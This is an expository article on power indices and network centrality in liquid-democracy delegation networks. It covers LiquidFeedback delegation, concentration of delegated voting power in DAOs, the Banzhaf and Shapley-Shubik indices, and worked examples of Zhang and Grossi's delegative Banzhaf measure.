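# Power indices and network centrality as measures of influence in delegation networks

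## Delegation networks and the people who gain influence in them

Liquid democracy is a form of voting in which each person, on each question, either votes directly or delegates the vote to someone else, who may cast it or pass it on again. One person can therefore end up casting a great many votes. Political parties and blockchain-based organisations have used the system. Researchers study influence in it with power indices from voting theory, which measure a person's chance of deciding the outcome. They also use centrality measures from network science, which score people by their position in a network, in this case by how many votes can flow to them. The two kinds of measure can rank the same people differently, even when applied to the same delegations.

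### How a vote travels

Much of the recent work on influence takes LiquidFeedback as its model. Jan Behrens, Axel Kistner, Andreas Nitsche and Björn Swierczek began writing this decision-making software in late 2009, as Behrens recounts in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy* (2017). A member of an organisation that uses it can name one default delegate for everything, a different one for a policy area such as transport, and another for a single issue. The most specific choice applies. Members usually set the broad delegations before they know which issues will come up, so a delegation is a standing instruction that applies when the member does not act on an issue.

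*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) distinguishes two ways for members to take back a delegated vote. In a recall, the member deliberately cancels the delegation, typically after losing confidence in the delegate. In a suspension, the member votes directly on an issue, and the software automatically ignores their outgoing delegation for that vote only. Suspension applies to each activity separately, so when a member joins the discussion of a proposal, they speak with their own weight, but the delegate still votes for them at the end unless they vote themselves.

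*Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) points out that academic work on liquid democracy often treats delegating and voting as exclusive choices in a one-off election. In such models, a delegator hands over the ballot and takes no further part in the vote. In LiquidFeedback, a delegator only names a stand-in and can still vote, which changes who has influence.

The field has no settled vocabulary, as Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos observe in their survey *Modeling Liquid Democracy* (2026). An example from *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2021) helps to define the terms. Daisy delegates to Ernie, Ernie and Alice both delegate to Bob, and Bob delegates to Chris. A delegation graph shows this with an arrow from each delegator to the person they chose. Chris is an endpoint because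 he has no outgoing arrow. Much of the literature calls endpoints "gurus", on the assumption that they are the people who will actually vote.

Behrens and colleagues reject that assumption. Chris doesn't have to vote, and Bob still can. If Bob votes directly, he casts four votes (his own and those of Alice, Ernie and Daisy) and Chris is left with one. So the endpoint, which is determined by the arrows, has to be kept distinct from the casting voter, the person who actually casts a ballot on a given issue for themselves and everyone they represent.

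The simplest measure of a voter's influence is one plus the number of people who delegate to them, directly or through others. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) calls this nominal weight. In a group of five, Chris has a nominal weight of 5, Bob 4, Ernie 2, and Alice and Daisy 1 each. The total is 13, more than the five votes available, because each figure is the number of votes that person would cast if they voted and none of their direct or indirect delegators did, and those conditions cannot all hold at once.

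Delegations can also form a cycle, in which they lead back to where they started. In an example from Brill and colleagues, A delegates to B, B to C and C to A, while D and E delegate to each other and F delegates to nobody. Suppose only A and F vote. A's own delegation lapses and A receives the votes of B and C, so A casts three votes and F casts one. The votes of D and E are lost because neither of them votes. Under suspension, the votes in a cycle are lost only when none of its members vote. If delegating rules out voting, they are always lost.

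The last term is the quota, the voting weight a proposal needs to pass. Zhang and Grossi (2020), in an earlier paper also titled *Power in Liquid Democracy*, require the quota to be more than half of the total weight and no more than all of it. With four voters and one vote each, the quota is three or four.

### Two networks of four voters

Zhang and Grossi use two tiny networks, with a quota of three, to show what nominal weight misses.

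```
Chain    1 ──> 2 ──> 3 ──> 4

Star     1 ──┐
         2 ──┼──> 4
         3 ──┘
```

Voters 1 to 4 have nominal weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the chain, and 1, 1, 1 and 4 in the star. Voter 4 is the endpoint of both networks and has the same nominal weight in each. Is voter 4 equally powerful in both?

There is a decent case for answering yes. If the other three voters do nothing, voter 4 casts every vote and decides the outcome alone, whichever network it is. That is enough for anyone who cares only about the ballots as they stand when they are counted.

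The argument for "no" starts from the fact that, under suspension, any of the other voters may vote directly. The table shows how many votes voter 4 still casts when exactly one of them does.

| Who votes besides voter 4 | Votes voter 4 casts in the chain | Votes voter 4 casts in the star |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 |
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the star, no other voter can single-handedly push voter 4 below the quota of three. In the chain, voter 2 can do so by voting directly, and so can voter 3, who would take away three of voter 4's four votes.

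If only the ballots of endpoints count, voter 3 has no power in either the chain or the star. Zhang and Grossi think this is wrong, because a delegator who passes on other people's votes controls what happens to them. In the chain, voter 3 could pass a proposal alone by voting for it directly, whereas in the star voter 3 has only one vote, the same as voters 1 and 2. If delegation were irrevocable, this difference would be smaller, though voter 3 would still have chosen beforehand where to send three votes in the chain or one in the star.

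### Why anyone wants a ranking

The oldest worry about liquid democracy is the "super-voter", a person at the end of so many delegation chains that the vote becomes a formality. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulates how this might happen. In the simulation, 150 voters arrive one after another and pick delegates, who may delegate onward. Nearly all chains end at one person when everyone can see the existing delegations, but voting power stays spread over about ten people when the choices are sealed. Because delegates in the model pass their votes to more popular delegates, the model nearly assumes some concentration, so the difference between the visible and sealed versions is more informative than the concentration itself.

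Grossi and Nitsche doubt that onward delegation is the problem. They argue that an operator who judges influence by nominal weight may cap the length of chains, and that members would then delegate directly to whoever they expect to vote. Chains would turn into stars, and the people at the centre would hold their votes more securely than before. This argument rests on a model and a guess about how members would react, and Nitsche is one of LiquidFeedback's developers, so it deserves some caution. But the table above shows the mechanism, so the choice of measure can affect which remedy looks sensible. Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues therefore want a measure that a platform can compute quickly enough to show members where power is gathering while a decision is still under way.

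The best current figures on concentration come from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO's members hold tokens and use them to vote, through software on a blockchain, on matters such as spending from a common treasury. Many members delegate their votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) has delegate-level data for 52 DAOs. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of all delegated voting power, and the ten largest together held about 98%. The quorum is the minimum vote that makes a decision valid, which is different from the quota a proposal needs to pass. Existing delegations could meet the quorum in 38 DAOs, and in 24 of those the largest delegate could meet it alone. In another 11, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined.

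The number of delegates needed to reach half the delegated power varies a good deal. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), it was one in ENS, which runs a naming service for blockchain addresses, 13 in Compound, a lending service, and 16 in Uniswap, a token exchange.

Most DAOs have no onward delegation, so these numbers are not evidence against it. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes the usual rule, where a token holder delegates to one address and the votes go no further. Under that rule, voter 4 in the four-voter chain would have only two votes, their own and voter 3's, while the star would be unchanged. So the concentration in DAOs comes from many holders, or a few very large ones, choosing the same delegates, as in the star.

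### Two questions about influence

A ranking of the people in a delegation graph can measure either how likely each person is to decide the vote or how many votes can reach them. The two measures may give the same order in a simple case, but a person can carry many votes and decide nothing. For example, with ten voters and a quota of six, the delegations might end at two people, one carrying six votes and the other four. As long as the delegations hold, the four votes make no difference to any outcome. A person's chance of deciding depends on the quota and on how others are likely to vote, while the number of votes that can reach them depends on the arrows in the graph and on how readily votes move along them. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review covering company ownership, supply chains and politics, makes much the same distinction between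 centrality measures, which judge an actor by position in the network, and game-theoretic measures, which judge an actor by the probability of being decisive in a winning coalition.

A delegate with half the votes may never use them, or may always side with the majority. Madhwal and colleagues are careful to present their figures as measures of capacity. Being able to meet the quorum alone does not mean a delegate has captured the organisation, since the proposal may still need a majority and nobody has shown that the delegate ever acted alone. Turnout was also low, with the votes cast on recent proposals coming to about 4.3% of all tokens in the median DAO. Zhang and Grossi cite work on LiquidFeedback voting records from Germany's Pirate Party, which suggests that the imbalance may be smaller in practice than in theory.

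### Where the ideas come from

The idea of passing on votes is older than any of these measures. In 1884 Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed a scheme for electing several members of parliament from one district. Each elector names one candidate, and after the count the candidates may "club their votes" to bring in others. The supplement that Dodgson added to *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* in 1885 gives an example with 11,999 ballots, three seats and a quota of 3,000 votes per seat. Gladstone gets 5,050 votes, Hartington 2,980 and Chamberlain 1,100, so only Gladstone is elected outright. Together they have 9,130 votes, enough to elect all three if they club them.

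Dodgson argued that an elector who trusts a man enough to send him to parliament can trust him with a spare vote. Behrens remarks that the same reasoning would support onward delegation. But in Dodgson's scheme only candidates transfer votes, they do so only once, and ordinary electors never vote on issues.

Behrens traces the missing features through the following century. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed letting citizens either represent themselves or choose a representative who would carry one vote for each supporter. Two years later James C. Miller added the ability to recall a representative at any time, and expected most voters to decide the major issues personally and leave the minor ones to a proxy. Rob Lanphier's proposal of about 1995 let voters override a "steward" on a particular decision without dismissing them, which amounts to suspending the delegation. Bryan Ford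 introduced onward delegation in the early 2000s.

The measures were first developed for purposes other than studying delegation. The geneticist Lionel Penrose published *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* in 1946, on how often one vote decides a result. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index of power in committees. The lawyer John Banzhaf independently reached an idea close to Penrose's in a 1965 law-review article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. In 1953 the statistician Leo Katz published *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis*, which scored people by who chose them and who chose those people in turn.

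Research on power indices and research on network centrality met only recently, in work on liquid democracy. Zhang and Grossi based their index for delegators on the work of Penrose and Banzhaf. Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues based theirs on a measure derived from Katz's, partly because, they said, the earlier index took too much work to compute. Grossi and Nitsche still list the relationship between the two approaches as an open question.

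## Influence as the chance of deciding the vote

Voting theorists treat votes as a means of changing results, so extra votes are useful only if they bring extra chances of doing so. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, defined voting power as "the ability to affect decisions through the process of voting". He measured a voter's power by counting all the possible combinations of votes in which that voter could reverse the outcome by switching sides.

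New York's highest court adopted this view in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, a case about county boards whose members cast different numbers of votes. The court considered each member's ability to get a measure passed or defeated, and held that the number of votes a member could cast did not determine that ability. It required the boards to produce computer analyses because no one could determine that ability just by reading the plans.

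In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, where a proposal needs a simple majority. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can. The largest member has more than three times as many votes as the smallest, yet they are equally powerful, because each needs exactly one ally.

A voter can also have votes but no power. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of Luxembourg in the European Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Since all the other weights were even, they could never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

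### Swing voters and pivotal voters

A simple game specifies whether each group of voters can pass a proposal. The empty group always loses, the group of all voters always wins, and a winning group still wins if someone joins it. In a weighted voting game, each voter has a weight, and a group wins if its combined weight reaches the quota. A swing voter for a losing group is a voter who would make it win by joining.

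Let *N* be the set of all *n* voters, and let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the group *S* wins and 0 if it loses. Then *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) is 1 when voter *i* is a swing voter for *S*, and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf measure of voter *i* is

$$B_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The other *n* − 1 voters can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups, counting the empty one. The sum is the number of those groups for which *i* is a swing voter, so the whole expression is the share of groups that *i* can swing. The Banzhaf index is this share divided by the sum of all voters' shares.

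Lionel Penrose had arrived at the Banzhaf measure in the 1940s by asking how likely a voter is to be on the winning side. If every combination of votes is equally likely, that probability is one half plus half the measure. The measure excludes the one half because even a voter with no power is on the winning side that often by luck.

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed a different count. Straffin (1988), in *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf Power Indices as Probabilities*, quotes their explanation. Everyone in a group is willing to vote for a bill, and they do so one at a time in a random order. Whoever completes the majority gets the credit for passing it, and a voter's index is the share of orderings in which they do this:

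$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here *s* is the number of voters in *S*. They can line up ahead of *i* in *s*! ways, and the remaining voters can line up behind *i* in (*n* − *s* − 1)! ways. Dividing the product of these two numbers by *n*!, the number of orderings of all the voters, gives the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

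Shapley and Shubik suggested reading the random order as voters' order of enthusiasm, with the keenest supporters first, rather than as the order in which they actually vote. Napel adds that the pivotal voter is then the least enthusiastic of those whose support the bill needs, and so is best placed to demand concessions.

Both formulas count swings and differ only in how they weight them. The Banzhaf measure gives every group the same weight, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives every group size the same total weight, so a group has more weight when fewer groups share its size. With five voters, there is one empty group and there are six possible pairs among the four voters other than *i*, so the empty group has a weight of 1/5 and each pair has a weight of 1/30.

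The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik measures also share most of their formal properties. Neither depends on what the voters are called, and both give zero to a voter who never makes a difference. Both also satisfy a "transfer" rule. If two voting rules are combined in two ways, one requiring a proposal to pass under both and the other under at least one, a voter's scores under the two combined rules have the same sum as their scores under the two originals. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, derived the Banzhaf measure from these properties plus a condition on the sum of all voters' scores. Changing that condition so that the scores always add up to one gives the Shapley-Shubik index.

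### Three voters with 5, 4 and 1 votes

Suppose ten voters delegate so that three endpoints hold all the votes. A holds five, B holds four and C holds only their own. The quota is six, so A and B win together with nine votes, A and C win with six, and all three win with ten. B and C lose with five.

The Banzhaf measure needs the four groups that the other two endpoints can form, including the empty one.

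| Voter | Votes | Groups the voter can swing | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | B alone; C alone; B and C | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| B | 4 | A alone | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| C | 1 | A alone | 1/4 | 1/5 |

B cannot swing the group of A and C because their six votes are already enough to win. C cannot swing the group of A and B for the same reason. By Penrose's formula, A is on the winning side seven times out of eight, and B and C are each on it five times out of eight.

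There are six orderings for the Shapley-Shubik index.

| Order | Running total of votes | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5, **9**, 10 | B |
| A, C, B | 5, **6**, 10 | C |
| B, A, C | 4, **9**, 10 | A |
| B, C, A | 4, 5, **10** | A |
| C, A, B | 1, **6**, 10 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 5, **10** | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orderings, B in one and C in one, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The formula gives the same answer for A, whose vote turns two groups of one from losing to winning, each with weight 1/6, and one group of two, with weight 1/3.

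B and C are equally powerful by both measures, because a proposal passes only if A and at least one of the other two support it. The three people who delegated to B have therefore added nothing to B's chance of deciding the vote. Nominal weight doesn't reflect this, although the gap between weight and power tends to shrink when there are many voters and none has a large weight.

### Straffin's two models

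Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that each index is the probability of being decisive under a particular model of how people vote. Give every voter some chance of saying yes to a proposal. The models differ in where that chance comes from. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, sets them out as follows:

- **Independence:** each voter's chance is a separate random draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of being decisive is then the Banzhaf measure.
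- **Homogeneity:** a single random draw gives one number between 0 and 1, which is the chance of saying yes for everybody. The probability of being decisive is then the Shapley-Shubik index.

Of the three endpoints, A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, and B is decisive only when A votes yes and C votes no. Under independence, each voter's chance of voting yes averages one half, so A is decisive with probability 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 and B with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

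Under homogeneity, with a shared chance *p*, A's probability of being decisive is 1 − (1 − *p*)² and B's is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all values of *p*, these are 2/3 and 1/6. B is decisive less often than under independence because B needs A and C to disagree, and people with shared leanings disagree less often. If *p* is 0.9, for example, B is decisive only 9% of the time.

Leech also proved that the first model's assumptions are stronger than necessary. The Banzhaf measure follows if the voters' chances are independent and each averages one half, so the voters can include both zealots who nearly always know their minds and others who are usually undecided. The Shapley-Shubik index does require the shared chance to be equally likely to take any value. Leech advises using the Banzhaf index when voters act independently and the Shapley-Shubik index when they share a set of values. By that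 advice, the Shapley-Shubik index might suit a political party's platform better than a body of unconnected token holders. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, object that the shared chance makes voters behave like identical clones, which is an assumption about the people as well as the rules.

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices rank voters in the same order in any weighted voting game. Napel explains that their rankings can differ only in games that no set of weights can reproduce, and cites an example from Straffin in which a proposal has to pass in two chambers. The first chamber has four equal members and needs two of them. The second needs three votes and has one member with two votes and three members with one each. The Banzhaf measure is 0.188 for a member of the first chamber and 0.172 for a one-vote member of the second. The Shapley-Shubik index reverses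 the order, giving 0.093 to the member of the first chamber and 0.105 to the one-vote member of the second.

Straffin's models explain the reversal. A member of the first chamber is decisive there when exactly one of the other three votes yes, which is most likely when support is low. If support is equally low in the second chamber, that chamber will probably reject the proposal anyway. A game whose only players are endpoints is always weighted, but a game that also credits delegators may not be, so the choice of index can matter more there.

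In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the random voting model behind the Banzhaf measure on American and European elections and rejected it. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the measure is mainly for judging rules, and that a fair judge of rules should ignore who happens to be voting. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't make everyone equally successful. Banzhaf answered a related complaint, that decisive votes are rare, by noting that people measure a rope's strength at its breaking point.

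That defence works well for someone writing a constitution, but less well for a platform that wants to show members where power is concentrating this month, because the platform has records of how those members vote.

### Influence or a share of the prize

The two indices also come from different ideas of what voters want. Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker named these ideas I-power and P-power in 1998. I-power is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, and P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide.

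Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence, while Shapley and Shubik measured how players divide a prize. The Shapley-Shubik index applies Shapley's 1953 solution for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and bargain over what they win. In the voting version, the winning side receives one unit and the index estimates each player's share, so the scores always add up to one.

The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes have no spoils to share. The group decides whether to act, and the result affects everyone, including those who voted against it. Coleman allowed for exceptions such as a party convention, where the winning candidate can reward the delegations that supported them. Felsenthal and Machover add that bargaining makes little sense in a secret ballot, where nobody can check whether the others kept the deal. They doubt that anyone will find a satisfactory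 measure of P-power. They also cite a study by Leech in which the Banzhaf index matched experts' opinions of large shareholders' real power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did.

The Shapley-Shubik index has a better defence than the prize. Napel considers decisions on a scale, such as how much to spend, where each voter has a preferred point and supports whichever option is nearer to it. Under majority rule, the voter in the middle, counting by weight, gets their preferred point. If the preferred points are independent draws from the same distribution, the Shapley-Shubik index is the probability of being that voter. It then measures influence over the content of a decision, while the Banzhaf measure covers a yes-or-no vote on a fixed text. A delegation platform where members amend proposals before voting on them involves both kinds of decision.

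The distinction between raw and scaled Banzhaf scores matters when comparing two systems. If three voters have one vote each, each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity, so a voter is half as likely to be decisive under unanimity. Scaled to add up to one, the scores are 1/3 under both rules. The scaled scores are right for measuring shares of a prize, but they don't show this loss of influence.

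Felsenthal and Machover point out that when Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, all ten existing members lost voting power by the Banzhaf measure. Ireland's Banzhaf index, the scaled figure, still went up because Ireland lost less than most. Delegation graphs change often as people add and withdraw delegations, so anyone who tracks the index could report that a delegate had gained power when their chance of deciding the vote had fallen.

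### Applying the indices to a delegation graph

The simplest way to apply these indices to a delegation graph, as in the 5, 4, 1 example, is to give each endpoint all the votes that reach them and treat the result as a weighted voting game. In Zhang and Grossi's formal version, everyone is a player, but a group wins only if the endpoints in it hold enough votes to reach the quota. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, applied both indices to the delegated voting weights of members of Germany's Pirate Party to find out how powerful its super-voters were in theory.

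The voting game has to be analysed again for each delegation graph, because power does not add up the way votes do. Under the 1958 European rules, the Banzhaf measures of France, Germany and Belgium summed to 0.8125. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the three had always voted together, their bloc's measure would have been 0.75. Delegation creates such a bloc, so an endpoint's power is not the sum of what the followers would have had on their own.

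In both the four-voter chain and the four-voter star, voter 4 is the only endpoint and holds all four votes. With a quota of three, voter 4 can swing all eight groups that the others can form and is pivotal in all 24 orderings, so voting theorists call voter 4 a dictator.

| Voter | Chain: Banzhaf measure | Chain: Shapley-Shubik index | Star: Banzhaf measure | Star: Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
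| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores are correct as long as nobody changes anything before the count. In that case, voter 3's score of zero is no more surprising than Luxembourg's.

Critics object that the scores are calculated as if the delegations were fixed, when delegators can change them. Voter 4 therefore scores the same in the chain as in the star, even though voter 3 could take away most of voter 4's votes in the chain.

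A delegator with no followers can matter more than a score of zero implies. Suppose one of the four people who delegated to A in the 5, 4, 1 example moves their vote to C. The endpoints then hold 4, 4 and 2 votes, and any two of them can reach six. All three now have a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, so A has lost a third of their power and C's has doubled, although the delegator who moved scores zero both before and after.

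D'Angelo, Delfaraz and Gilbert (2021), in *Computation and Bribery of Voting Power in Delegative Simple Games*, give an example with two political parties. One leader has 12 votes, some of which arrive through intermediaries, and the other has 11, all from direct supporters. In a majority vote, the endpoint game makes the first leader a dictator, with 12 votes out of 23. But that leader could lose five votes to a single defection, while the rival can lose at most three.

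Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert raise a different problem in *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (2023). A measure of the power that comes from the rules alone shouldn't take a particular delegation graph as given, because the graph results from the voters' choices. Their measure starts from a network of who could delegate to whom and treats the actual choices as random.

Banzhaf made a similar distinction in 1968 between inequalities built into a voting system and those that arise from citizens' free choices, such as the weak position of a Republican in a solidly Democratic state. He thought only the built-in kind counted against a system's fairness. In liquid democracy, the rules give everyone one vote, and the unequal weights come from people choosing delegates. So a high score for an endpoint is not evidence that the rules are unfair, though it can still give members good reason to reconsider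 their delegations.

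## Counting the delegators in a power index

The endpoint game gives every delegator a score of zero, even one who forwards three of the four votes. Zhang and Grossi wanted a measure that credits delegators too, so they kept the Banzhaf formula but changed the rule for which groups win.

### A vote needs its whole path

In the endpoint game, a group gets every vote that reaches an endpoint in the group, even if the people who sent those votes are outside it. So voter 4 wins alone in the four-voter chain. In Zhang and Grossi's stricter delegative game, a vote counts for a group only if the group contains the voter, the endpoint and everyone on the path between them.

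D'Angelo and colleagues call the members who meet this condition active. In the chain's group {1, 3, 4}, voters 3 and 4 are active, but voter 1 is not, because voter 2 is missing. The group therefore has two votes. The group {1, 2, 3} has no votes, since every path in the chain ends at voter 4.

Let *A*(*S*) be the active members of a group *S*, let *wᵢ* be the number of votes that voter *i* starts with, and let *q* be the quota. Then

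$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{i \in A(S)} w_i \ge q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this *v*, the formula for swing voters gives the delegative Banzhaf measure, and the formula for pivotal voters gives the delegative Shapley-Shubik value. Zhang and Grossi studied only the Banzhaf version, and D'Angelo and colleagues added the Shapley-Shubik version. If nobody delegates, all members of every group are active, and the game is an ordinary weighted voting game.

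Zhang and Grossi justify the path condition by comparing two endpoints with the same nominal weight. One has ten direct delegators. The other has one direct delegator, to whom nine other people delegated, so it would lose all ten votes if that intermediary left. A rule that required only the delegator and the endpoint would count the intermediary's departure as one lost vote.

D'Angelo and colleagues give a political reason. A subleader on the left of a party may be unable to endorse its moderate leader without losing credibility with their supporters, but can endorse a second subleader who endorses the leader. If the second subleader quits, the first has no reason to stay with the leader, so the leader's support depends on the second subleader.

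### The chain and the star

With a quota of three, the chain has two winning groups, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. The star has four: {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. Voters 1, 2 and 3 form a losing group in both networks because voter 4 is the only endpoint.

Each Banzhaf measure is a share of the eight groups that the other three voters can form.

| Network | Voter | Groups the voter can swing | Banzhaf measure | Shapley-Shubik value |
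|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | 2 | {3, 4}, {1, 3, 4} | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Chain | 3 | {2, 4}, {1, 2, 4} | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Chain | 4 | {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Star | 1 | {2, 4}, {3, 4} | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Star | 2 | {1, 4}, {3, 4} | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Star | 3 | {1, 4}, {2, 4} | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Star | 4 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the chain, a proposal needs voters 2, 3 and 4, so whichever of them joins last is pivotal, and each of the three has a Shapley-Shubik value of 1/3. In the star, voter 4 is pivotal when they join third or fourth, so their value is 1/2. A leaf (one of the three delegators in the star) is pivotal only when they join third and voter 4 has already joined, so each leaf's value is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6.

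Under the endpoint game, voter 4 was a dictator in both networks. Once delegators are counted, voter 4 is twice as powerful by the Banzhaf measure at the centre of the star as at the end of the chain, where it cannot form a winning coalition without voters 2 and 3. Voter 1's score also differs between the two networks, although its nominal weight is 1 in both.

The star's centre is twice as powerful as a leaf by the Banzhaf measure and three times as powerful by the Shapley-Shubik value. Scaling the Banzhaf scores to add up to one is misleading here too. Voter 3 has a measure of 1/4 in both networks, but the scaled index is 1/3 in the chain and 1/5 in the star. The scaled index is higher in the chain only because the unscaled scores there have a smaller total.

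The delegative game also greatly narrows the gap between the two party leaders in D'Angelo and colleagues' example, the first of whom is a dictator in the endpoint game. With a quota of 12, the delegative Banzhaf measure is 25/64 (about 0.39) for the first leader and 21/64 (about 0.33) for the second. The first leader still ranks higher, even though all of the second leader's support is direct.

### Voters with no power

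Zhang and Grossi list three ways in which a voter can have no power in the delegative game:

- The voter abstains.
- The voter's delegations lead into a cycle, so the vote never reaches an endpoint.
- The voter is too far from the endpoint.

Distance here is the number of votes, rather than steps, that the endpoint and everyone between the voter and the endpoint started with. If this distance is at least the quota, the people whose presence the voter needs can already win without that voter. This is true of voter 1 in the chain, because voters 2, 3 and 4 together started with exactly the three votes that a proposal needs.

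In an assembly of a thousand people with one vote each, a voter would have to be about five hundred steps from the endpoint to lose all power this way. This happens much more easily when people start with unequal weights, as in a DAO. If an endpoint's own tokens meet the quota, everyone who delegates to that endpoint is powerless, even those one step away.

Unequal weights also make the list incomplete. Luxembourg neither abstained nor delegated, and it still had no power in the Council of Ministers.

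Every member of a delegation cycle scores zero. This is hard to defend on a platform where voters can suspend their delegations, because any member of the cycle could vote directly and cast the votes of the rest.

### Five conditions that single out the Banzhaf measure

Zhang and Grossi proved that the delegative Banzhaf measure is the only one that meets five conditions. They adapted these from an earlier result about ordinary voting games:

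- A voter who never makes a difference scores zero.
- A voter whose presence alone decides whether a group wins scores one.
- Two voters who make the same difference to every group have equal scores.
- If a delegator merges with their delegate, or two endpoints merge, the new voter's score is the sum of the two old scores.
- The transfer rule holds when two delegation networks combine.

The merger condition is consistent with the example of France, Germany and Belgium, which would have had less power as a bloc than the sum of their separate measures, because the condition covers only two voters at a time and each merger changes everyone else's score. In the chain, voters 3 and 4 have 1/4 each, and merging them produces a voter with 1/2. Voter 2's score then rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because a proposal now needs only voter 2 and the merged pair. If voter 2 then joins the pair, the new voter has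 three votes and a score of 1, although the three original scores summed to 3/4.

The Shapley-Shubik value fails this condition. Voters 3 and 4 in the chain each have 1/3, for a total of 2/3, but if they merged they would have only 1/2.

The proof splits a network into smaller games that require unanimity. If a proposal needs all of *k* voters, the conditions imply that each of them has a score of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. The transfer rule then combines the scores from these games. The star splits into the trios {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Voter 4 has 1/4 in each trio, for a total of 3/4. This counts some swings more than once, because any two trios overlap when all four voters are present. The score in a unanimous group of four is 1/8, so the rule subtracts 1/8 for each of the three pairs of trios and adds back 1/8 for all three together. The result is 3/4 − 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, as in the table. A leaf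 belongs to only two of the trios, so its score is 1/2 − 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

This theorem is a good reason to use the Banzhaf formula only if one already accepts the delegative game, because all five of its conditions depend on that game. For example, "never makes a difference" means that the voter never makes a difference in the delegative game. Someone who thinks that a vote should still count when an intermediary is lost could agree with the idea behind each condition and end up with different scores.

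Zhang and Grossi also proved three properties of the measure. A voter never gains power by delegating instead of voting directly. A delegate is always at least as powerful as each of their direct delegators. Delegating directly to someone gives the delegator at least as much power as delegating to the same person through an intermediary.

The first of these also affects voters who neither delegate nor receive a delegation. With four direct voters and a quota of three, each voter has a Banzhaf measure of 3/8. If only voter 1 delegates, to voter 4, then voter 4 rises to 1/2 and the other three fall to 1/4. Voters 1, 2 and 3 could previously pass a proposal against voter 4's wishes, but now they cannot, because voter 1's vote needs voter 4. A delegate can also lose power by receiving an extra indirect delegation.

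If delegating reduces a voter's power, a power-seeking voter needs another reason to delegate. Zhang and Grossi give one in a model where voters try to identify the right answer and value their power multiplied by the accuracy of whoever votes on their behalf. In one example with six voters and a quota of four, voter 1 is right 51% of the time and can delegate to someone who is right 90% of the time. Delegating cuts voter 1's power from 5/16 to 3/16 but raises power multiplied by accuracy from about 0.159 to 0.169, so voter 1 delegates. When anyone may delegate to anyone, the model always has a stable outcome in which every delegator delegates directly to the most accurate voter.

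### Power to withhold a vote

Colley and colleagues interpret the delegative Banzhaf measure as a probability, as Straffin did for the ordinary one. In their model, each voter privately likes or dislikes the proposal with equal probability. An endpoint votes according to that opinion. A delegator counts as a supporter if they like the proposal and their delegate also counts as a supporter, and otherwise as an opponent. A voter's delegative Banzhaf measure is then the probability that a change in their opinion would change the result.

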